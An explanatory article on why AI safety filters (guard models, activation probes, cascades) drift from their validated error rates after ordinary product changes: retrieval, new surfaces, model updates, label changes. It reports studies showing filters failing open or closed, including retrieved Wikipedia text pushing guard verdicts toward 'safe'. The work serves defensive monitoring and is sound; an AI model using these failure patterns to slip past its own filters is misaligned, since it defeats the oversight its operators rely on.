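# How ordinary product changes cause AI safety filters to fail

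## What is a safety filter, and what does validating it show?

A safety filter is a component of an AI product that checks the main model's inputs, outputs or planned actions. The main model is the large language model that answers the user. The filter is separate from it and scores each item for harm. If the score is high enough, the product blocks the item, reroutes it (to a human reviewer, for example) or flags it for later attention. Many vendors call these filters guardrails. Developers also train main models to refuse harmful requests, so a filter is usually an extra safeguard that a company can retune or replace without retraining the main model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, describes such filters as widespread in chat applications.

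A company normally measures a safety filter's error rates before switching it on. The filter then runs for months while other teams change the product, for example by connecting it to a document store, opening it to users in another country, or swapping in a newer model. These changes alter the material the filter receives, so its error rates can differ from the test results even if all the users are honest and the filter's code stays the same.

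### Where filters sit

When a customer asks a shop's online assistant why an order is late, an input filter can check the question before the main model receives it. The product may then search the shop's help pages and add the relevant passages to the question. This step is called retrieval, and the passages are called retrieved text. If the assistant can use tools, which are other programs it can call, the main model may propose an action such as looking up the order in a database. The product runs the lookup and returns the result to the model as more text. Finally, the model writes an answer, which an output filter can check on its way to the customer.

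Microsoft lists four points at which a filter can act on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints apply only to agents (systems in which the model takes actions as well as giving answers), and Microsoft labels them as previews. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds checkpoints for retrieved documents and for the course of the conversation, and notes that input and output filters are the most common. A product with only those two types may therefore pass a help page or a database record to the model unchecked.

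Even the term "output filter" covers different arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the AI company Anthropic that rescored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut the answer off once the score passed a limit. It checked only the answer, while a separate filter checked the input. A year later Anthropic replaced both with a single filter that checks the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless out of context.

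### Kinds of filter

The simplest filters are rules, such as a pattern that matches credit card numbers. They take little compute and are predictable, but they catch only what someone wrote a rule for.

A guard model is a filter that is itself a language model or a fine-tuned text classifier. According to *Opir* (2026), guard models built on general-purpose language models dominate the current generation, while small classifiers of around 300 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) cost less to run but have somewhat less coverage and accuracy. Among the larger models, Meta's Llama Guard grew from 7 billion parameters in 2023 to 12 billion in 2025, according to *TRACE* (2026), which also lists Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion.

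An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal states instead of the text. The main model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for spotting cyberattack requests performed about as well as full language models doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

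Companies often combine these in a cascade, where a filter that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful items to one that needs more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual production order as fixed patterns, then a guard model, then checks on business rules and output format. Kramár and colleagues cleared a request if the probe's score was low, flagged it if the score was high, and sent anything in between to a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that screened all traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalated suspicious exchanges to a guard model. In a month-long shadow run, where the cascade's decisions on live traffic were logged but not enforced, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. The probe could be set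 to escalate readily because escalation alone did not inconvenience the user.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most filters produce a numerical score and act when it is at or above a cut-off called the threshold, which somebody has to choose. The counts below are for one million requests to an imaginary product where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
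| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it catches, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. The filter's operating point is its pair of error rates at the threshold in use.

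Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but misses more harm. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) give counts for a similar tradeoff between two filter designs in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Without a filter, their small language model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts and failed to answer 3 of 250 harmless ones. With a filter on the input, it answered 17 harmful prompts and failed to answer 27 harmless ones. With a gentler design, which reviewed the model's answer in selected cases, it answered 40 harmful prompts and failed to answer 10 harmless ones. The best option depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembled an attack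 less heavily than a missed attack.

Researchers often summarise a filter with a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing designs but a poor guide to what a deployed filter will do. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. The scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages about gambling harm (AUROC 1.000), but the service still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones.

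The gap can be much wider. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks but caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold with a 5.4% false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 7.6% raised detection to 100%, because the missed jailbreaks had scores just below the original threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting safety classifiers reason before deciding improved their overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate, one classifier's detection fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

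### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

Even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, just 90 of the 10,089 flags in the table are correct, fewer than 1 in 100, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, still fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. At a rate of 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, there would be about 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones, so about 1 flag in 12 would be correct.

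Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

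Test sets tend to hide the problem because they usually contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. In Tuzhykov's English test of social-engineering messages (attempts to manipulate someone into giving up money or access), 95.7% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, about 18% of the flags would be correct at the same measured error rates. Tuzhykov's own, more cautious figure is 8.3%, because it also uses the unfavourable end of each error estimate.

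### What validation establishes

Validating a filter means running it on a sample of items whose correct labels are known and counting its mistakes. *AI RMF 1.0*, a guide to managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international definition in which validation provides evidence that requirements "for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". It also calls for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. A validation result therefore applies to a particular use under particular conditions.

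Part of the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. Tuzhykov saw no false alarms on the English messages about payment fraud, but the sample was small enough that a true false-positive rate of 3.2% would also fit. A larger sample reduces this error, but live traffic may still differ in kind from the sample.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much that can matter. They set detectors' thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which of four main models it was guarding. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt caused the problem, not the small sample size.

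A mismatch between test data and live traffic can also make the refusal rate lower in the live product than in testing. For two of their earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Mathematical guarantees also depend on the data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) derives such guarantees for guardrails, but each applies only to the distribution of inputs used for certification.

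An error rate therefore needs to come with a description of the filter's validated conditions: the languages, input types, lengths, formats, user groups and model version on which the error rate was measured. For example, Tuzhykov's figures cover six kinds of harm in synthetic text in English, Ukrainian and mixtures involving Ukrainian. They apply to one dated release of a service that was putting out new releases almost daily. Kramár and colleagues list the stages at which they used each kind of input, so readers can see that they used very long prompts in the final test but not to choose the thresholds.

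An average over those conditions can also mislead. Across languages, Tuteliq Detect flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 63.6% of reports from bystanders, which Tuzhykov sent without the settings that the service offers for reports. A platform might add a button for reporting trouble and leave those settings off. If bystander reports then made up half of its harmful items, and the filter still flagged each kind of item at the same rate as in the test, detection over the two groups would fall to about 79%.

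Validating the classifier also tests less than validating the whole product. Sharma and colleagues report that in Anthropic's early trials, a filter correctly flagged harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### Change without an attacker

Much of the research on safety filters concerns deliberate evasion, in which someone who wants harmful material from a model rewrites a request until the filter misses it. A benign distribution shift is a change in the filter's inputs that arises from ordinary use or product changes, without anyone trying to evade the filter. Because nobody is steering the change toward missed harm, it can just as easily cause false alarms on legitimate work.

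Good results against attackers are therefore weak evidence of how a filter will treat ordinary users. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, an activation probe stopped attacks nearly as well as a guard model did, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. NIST also separates the two subjects, treating robustness across circumstances as part of validity and protection against attack as part of security. Axelsson warned in 1999 that alarm patterns might raise false alarms on new and quite probable harmless traffic that their designers had not known about.

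Several routine product changes can take a filter outside its validated conditions. Retrieval adds documents that the user did not write and makes inputs far longer. Tools add machine-written records and proposed actions. A launch in another country brings new languages. Images and audio may take a route that the filter does not cover; Microsoft's system, for example, excludes the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper. New groups of users bring their own vocabulary, and their routine work questions can sound alarming, as when a nurse asks about lethal doses or a security engineer asks about an old break-in. A new underlying model changes the wording of the answers that an output filter receives and the internal states on which developers trained any activation probe.

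## Why can an unchanged filter start making more errors?

A guard model with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time. Its error rates can still change, because each rate is an average over the items it receives. The false-positive rate, for example, depends on which harmless items people send. With an activation probe, a new main model can also change the score of the same prompt.

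Statisticians describe such changes with a joint probability distribution, P(x, y), where x is the item the filter receives and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless. Dataset shift is any difference in P(x, y) between the test data and live traffic. *Shift Happens* (2021) divides it into covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift and a category for all other shifts, using the scheme from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). The names still vary. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists seven alternatives to "prior probability shift" alone, including "label shift" and "target shift".

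### Scores that move past the threshold

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of items, P(x), while the correct label for any given item, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a new feature might bring in more technical questions, which reviewers would label by the same rules as before. If the filter tends to score these questions higher, more harmless ones will reach the threshold.

Suppose that harmless items have normally distributed scores (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful items have the same distribution but with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of the harmless items and 75% of the harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.983. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives the formula for two such curves: AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where d is the distance between the means in standard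 deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table shows what happens if every score moves by the same amount and the threshold stays at 2.326.

| Scores | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As validated | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All higher by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| All lower by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

When the scores rise by 0.5, the filter blocks more than three times as many harmless items. It also catches more harm, but the company will probably hear about the false alarms first. When the scores fall by 1, false alarms nearly disappear, but the filter misses 63% of the harm instead of 25%. Users are unlikely to complain, because honest users see fewer interruptions and users whose harmful requests succeed have no reason to report them. The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the order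 of the scores, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that order.

In real data, scores rarely all shift by the same amount. Tsatsos trained activation probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions share alarming words with harmful ones ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in another public benchmark, OR-Bench, because the harmful prompts there had lower scores. The AUROC was also lower, at 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, so the harmful and harmless scores were also less well separated.

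### The traffic mix

A surface is one place where users or programs meet the model, such as a chat app, a coding agent or a programming interface. If a filter guards several surfaces, its overall false-positive rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of surface 1 × rate on surface 1) + (share of surface 2 × rate on surface 2) + …

The shares are shares of harmless traffic, which are almost the same as shares of all traffic when harm is rare.

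Suppose the company in the example launches a coding agent that soon accounts for 20% of harmless traffic. Harmless scores on this surface have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1.2, perhaps because code and error messages are unusual inputs for the filter. The threshold is only 1.52 spreads above that mean, so the filter flags 6.4% of the agent's harmless items. The overall false-alarm rate roughly doubles, from 1% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6.4%, or 2.1%. That figure doesn't show that the increase is confined to coding users, who account for a fifth of the harmless traffic but about 60% of the false alarms. The rate for chat users is still 1%. If harmful items score the same on both surfaces, the overall AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.975.

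The overall rate can also change while the rate on every surface stays constant. If the coding agent grows to half of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 3.7%. A surface with 2% of the traffic could have a false-positive rate of 20%, and the overall rate would still be only about 1.4%. *Available Guardrails* similarly warns that a gate that is safe overall may be unsafe for one tool or one category of policy.

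### How common harm is

Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the proportions of harmful and harmless items, while P(x | y), what each kind looks like, stays the same. The false-positive rate is calculated only from harmless items and the detection rate only from harmful ones, so neither rate changes. The number of mistakes of each type and the share of flags that are correct do change.

Among one million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the example filter catches 75 harmful requests, misses 25 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If harmful requests become ten times as common, it misses 250. The share of its flags that are correct rises from 0.7% to 7%, so human reviewers might even think the filter had improved. The total number of flags rises by only about 7%, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

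The shift also matters if a company treats scores as probabilities. González and colleagues point out that scores that are accurate probabilities on one sample will not in general be accurate on another where harm is more or less common. *Shift Happens* describes a correction using Bayes' theorem, but it requires knowing how common harm is in the new sample.

Launches often change both the items and the proportions at once. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the distinction between covariate shift and prior probability shift is subtle and depends mostly on whether we assume that items determine labels or labels determine items.

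### Labels that no longer fit

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the correct label for a given item, while the items stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of a story that may be local news for one newspaper and world news for another. For a safety filter, a request for a named person's home address might be routine in a payroll tool and harmful in a public chat app.

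Concept shift can cause errors even if the filter's scores stay the same. If the company reruns its old test set, it will get its old error rates, because the labels still follow the old rules. To measure the new error rates, someone has to label the items again under the new rules. A filter's vendor can also cause concept shift by redefining what counts as harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) left successive releases of Llama Guard out of its main comparisons because the hazard categories had changed between releases.

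### Replacing the main model

Replacing the main model doesn't affect an input filter that reads only the user's text. For an output filter, the new model's style of answering is a covariate shift, meaning that the filter's inputs differ from those it was trained on. An activation probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the main model's internal states. The weights are fixed, so a change in those states will raise or lower the score unless its weighted effects add up to zero.

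Shire and Kim isolated this last effect by changing the model and keeping the prompts fixed. They trained each probe on an existing model's internal states for 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set a threshold that flagged at most 1% of a separate group of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the model's successor and applied the old probe and threshold to its internal states.

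They tested 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates again on another set of prompts, making 18 cases. For each case, they averaged the results over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it. They said a filter "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

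In the study's first phase, 8 of the 9 cases failed closed. In the second phase, 2 of the 9 failed closed and 1 failed open. The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version, which continues text, to its instruction-tuned version, which answers requests. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. Six of these cases are below.

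| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of instruction tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
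| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of instruction tuning | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

(The first ratio is 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from their 1,000 divisions. Detection rates are not comparable between all rows, since the study used two sets of prompts.)

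All ten cases that failed closed also had higher detection rates, as in the example where every score rises. After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the filter's detection rate halved and false alarms almost disappeared, much as in the example where every score falls. This is the only such case among the 18, so it shows that updates can make a filter fail open but not how often this happens.

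The false-positive rate tripled after the change from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, even though the change looks minor. At the layer where the two models' internal states differed most, a standard measure of similarity was still 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match.

In one test, errors rose especially sharply on harmless prompts with alarming words. A probe at one of Mistral-7B's middle layers flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the model's instruction tuning and 48.0% afterwards.

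The study's two phases cannot show that updates to instruction-tuned models are safer than the step from base model to instruction-tuned model, because the input format also differed. The first phase gave the models each prompt as plain text, while the second gave it to the instruction-tuned models inside their chat template, the markers and standing instructions that normally surround a user's message. The phases also used different amounts of data, and only the second used a rule fixed in advance to choose its updates.

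Other results also suggest that format matters. In the second phase, three updates changed the template or its standing instructions along with the model, and both of that phase's fail-closed cases were among these three. Shire and Kim also tried probes that read the model's internal states at the end of the templated prompt instead of averaging them over the user's words. With those probes, no case in the second phase failed closed, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed open instead. That analysis also chose a new layer for each probe, so it does not isolate the cause, but it does suggest that the direction of failure depends on how the probe works as well as on the update.

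The number of failures also depends on the target false-positive rate. With thresholds set for a 5% rate, 5 of the 18 cases failed closed and 1 failed open. Five cases that had counted as failures at the 1% target no longer did. They had been fairly near the cut-off, with ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare two kinds of training. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety training data, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, it was 1.6 times its target. After 100 steps, the rates were about 10 and 1.4 times the target, respectively. They think safety training moved harmless prompts slightly toward the side of the probe that represents harm. A company could therefore increase its filter's false positives by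 making its main model safer. However, Shire and Kim did only one training run with each collection, on one model. Changing the type of graphics processor without changing the model altered the false-positive rate by no more than 0.3%.

### Why the false-positive rate changes so much

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change: the mean and the spread of the harmless scores. Their two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score and moves it as follows:

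adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread after it. The model then counts how many adjusted scores reach the old threshold.

In the second phase, they tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer, and recorded their predictions before they had any of the scores. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the combinations. Many of these were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 combinations where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's predictions were that close in 17. A simpler version that adjusted only the mean was that close in 9.

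In the earlier coding agent example, the rise of 0.5 in the mean would by itself raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and the wider spread raises it further to 6.4%. The spread matters because a 1% target puts the threshold far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a slightly wider spread pushes many more items past it. However, the two-moment model cannot forecast an update's effect, because it needs scores from the new model.

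### Estimating the new rate

Once the new model is available, a company can run its stored harmless prompts through the model and compare the scores with the old ones. This requires no new labeling because the company already knows the prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim's version of this check assumes the scores are normally distributed and uses their mean and spread to estimate the share above the threshold before and after the update. It raises an alarm if that share has at least doubled or at least halved. In the coding-agent example, the estimate would rise from 1% to 6.4%, triggering the alarm.

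They compared this rate estimate with a check based on AUROC, using criteria from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. That check raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. Across 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, the rate estimate flagged 91.8% of those where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. The AUROC check raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 1.9% of the combinations where the rate had doubled or halved.

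Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 93.6% of the damaged combinations and clearing 88.6% of the rest. Neither method is exact. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts are above the threshold to begin with, so chance has a large effect on the count.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a more general alarm that looks for any difference between two sets of scores, did worse in practice. It flagged 96.6% of the damaged combinations but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones. Scores often change in ways that hardly affect the tail near the threshold.

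### Re-setting the threshold

To repair the filter, the company scores the same stored prompts with the new model and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them, without changing the probe. In the nine cases of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Setting a new threshold does not always return detection to its old level. After Mistral-7B's instruction tuning, the old threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, but with a 15% false-positive rate. The new threshold caught 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. Detection also fell somewhat on the second set of prompts after the same update, while in the other seven cases it stayed close to its old level or rose above it. A company can only find out how detection has changed by testing the filter on labelled harmful prompts.

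The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic the filter will face. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous paper, *The Base Case* (2026), in which a similar repair restored the false-positive rate only when the prompts came from the population used to validate the threshold. So stored prompts from a chat app can provide a correction when the model changes, but not when a coding agent launches.

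Setting the threshold from recent live traffic would avoid that difficulty, but it can fail when the share of harmful traffic changes. Shire and Kim found the old threshold's rank among the scores of recent traffic, then set the new threshold at the same rank among the new model's scores. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful items took up the highest ranks and pushed the threshold upward, and detection fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%. The method caused this loss, because a change in the harmful share alone (a prior probability shift) doesn't affect a fixed threshold's error rates.

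Duan proposed a different repair, which learns a mathematical map from the new model's internal states to the old model's and then applies the old probe. By Duan's criteria, it restored the AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map on 27 cases, including nine fine-tunes of their own. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. A company that uses this repair should still measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

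### What other studies found

Two other studies support the idea that a threshold can fail while the ranking of scores holds up. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case* found this pattern with a 5% target. In that paper, updates to instruction-tuned models changed the false-positive rate less than updates to base models did. This makes it more likely that the kind of update explains part of the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases, but the problem with input format remains.

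Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model). On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concluded that such probes are reusable. At their default threshold, however, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos therefore advises recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset.

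In Duan's tests, the ranking itself often got worse after fine-tuning. Duan tested probes for four tasks on two models, across 2,520 combinations of task, update, layer and probe version. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of combinations. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of them. Probes for personal information were affected most. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases showed a drop of 0.05 or more.

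Shire and Kim could not explain the disagreement, because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differed. The choice of layer may partly explain it. Duan's figures cover six layers of each model, while Shire and Kim's 18 cases use only the layer that worked best before the update. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

Both studies found that the information a probe needs usually survives the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that newly trained probes made fewer errors in telling true statements from false ones on instruction-tuned versions of the model OLMo-3 than on its base version.

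*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for classifiers that read embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text produced by a language model. Shifting the embeddings by about one degree cut the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. But the shift was artificial, and the studies of real updates above found no drop close to that size. The paper also found harmful and harmless text 20% harder to separate in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Shire and Kim and Tsatsos, like *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that newly trained probes generally did slightly better on instruction-tuned models, so the evidence currently leans against that finding.

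It may be possible to build probes that depend less on one model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each prompt by how far its internal states are from those of several hundred reference prompts. After an update, the company runs the reference prompts through the new model too, so the reference points shift along with the internal states of other prompts. These probes lost less performance after model updates than standard probes did. Bakker and Louizos measured performance mainly by AUROC, so a company would still need to check the false-positive rate at its own threshold.

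## What happens when the filter must read retrieved documents and very long inputs?

Retrieval changes a filter's input even when users keep asking the same questions. Before a shop connects its help pages, its input filter might receive only "Why is my order late?" Afterward, the filter may receive instructions, several pages of help text and then the same question. The question is still harmless, so this is a covariate shift, and it can affect every request from the day of the launch.

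### Harmless documents change verdicts

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) affects safety filters. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long. Each prompt followed a standard template, with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and the documents, then the passages, and finally the question.

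Five guard models judged every question twice, once alone and once inside the template. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. The other two were OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which She and colleagues prompted to act as guard models.

Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the two verdicts differ. It needs no labels, so a company could compute it on its own traffic. A flip can also correct a mistake, so they separately counted negative flips, where a correct verdict becomes wrong.

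On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on harmful questions flipped, and 72% of those flips were negative, meaning the filter missed a question it had previously caught. The average false-negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts flipping and about 90% of those flips negative. Out of every 100 harmful questions, it missed about 22 that it had caught before and caught about 2 that it had missed.

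To test output filters, She and colleagues had eight language models write 54,179 answers to the templated questions. Each guard model judged each answer twice, once with the bare question and once with the full template. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The answers had no ground-truth labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were negative. That figure is rough because they checked only 30 flips per guard model, and the share varied from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4.

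A guard model's stability as an input filter was a poor guide to its stability as an output filter. Gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped.

### Which documents cause the flips

Adding just one document caused most of the flips. For three of the five input filters, the flip rate barely changed between one document and ten. As an output filter, gpt-oss-20B had a flip rate of 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight, while the rates of the other output filters rose by at most 1.5 points.

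The flip rate can stay steady while a filter gets worse at catching harmful questions. With one document, 50.4% of Llama Guard 3's flips on harmful questions were negative, meaning new misses, so they nearly cancelled out the new catches. With ten documents, 75.1% were negative, though the flip rate had hardly changed. A company that tracks only the flip rate could therefore add documents without noticing the increase in misses.

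She and colleagues also swapped the matching passages for random ones from Wikipedia. Three input filters then flipped less often, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. Four of the five output filters also flipped less often, perhaps because irrelevant text is easier to ignore. Replacing the keyword search with Contriever, which matches passages by meaning, lowered flip rates for all the input filters and four of the output filters, but many flips remained. Of the models that wrote the answers, Google's Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in gpt-oss-20B.

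### Documents push verdicts toward "safe"

The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from XSTest and OR-Bench. Adding documents changed the input filters' verdicts on about 14% of them. A third of these changes were new false alarms and the rest corrected existing ones, so the documents lowered the false-positive rate overall.

Wikipedia passages thus seem to make guard models more likely to return "safe", whatever the question. This resembles the earlier example in which every score falls. She and colleagues suggest that guard models may associate informative text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated, but they did not test either explanation.

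The effect could be weaker or even reversed in some products. The harmless questions came from benchmarks built to provoke false alarms, so there were many false alarms to correct. Ordinary questions from a shop's customers would cause few. All the documents came from an encyclopedia, and retrieving security incident reports instead might well make a harmless question look more dangerous.

Two simple remedies barely helped. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points as an input filter and 1.5 points as an output filter. Gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Prompting the guard models to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate of all five output filters and three of the five input filters, but it raised the share of flips that were negative for four of the input filters.

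### The bare question or the full prompt

A company can avoid these flips by showing the input filter only the user's question. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers this option in Bedrock, its service for building AI products. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that developers can tag the parts of a prompt that the filter should check. It suggests tagging only the question when the search results come from trusted sources, which also makes checking cheaper and faster. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, also from AWS, describes the option of checking the question before the search.

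By default, most of Bedrock's filters read the whole prompt if it has no tags. When a team adds retrieval to an untagged product, the filter therefore goes from reading only the user's question to reading the full prompt, including the retrieved documents, perhaps without the team noticing. If the team had already tagged the question, the filter still reads only the question, and nothing checks the new documents.

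A filter that reads only the question will miss harmful text in a document, as well as requests that are harmful only because of what a document contains. For example, "Make the second document more persuasive" is harmful if the document is a fraudulent email, but not if it is a cover letter. Skipping documents also becomes harder to justify if the product later searches the open web or accepts uploads from users.

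A filter that reads the full prompt can in principle catch both problems, but it is subject to the flips She and colleagues measured. It may also block an honest user because of something in a document the user never saw. A company could check the question and each document separately, though this would require more calls to the filter. Separate checks would still miss the fraudulent email if neither the request nor the document looked harmful by itself.

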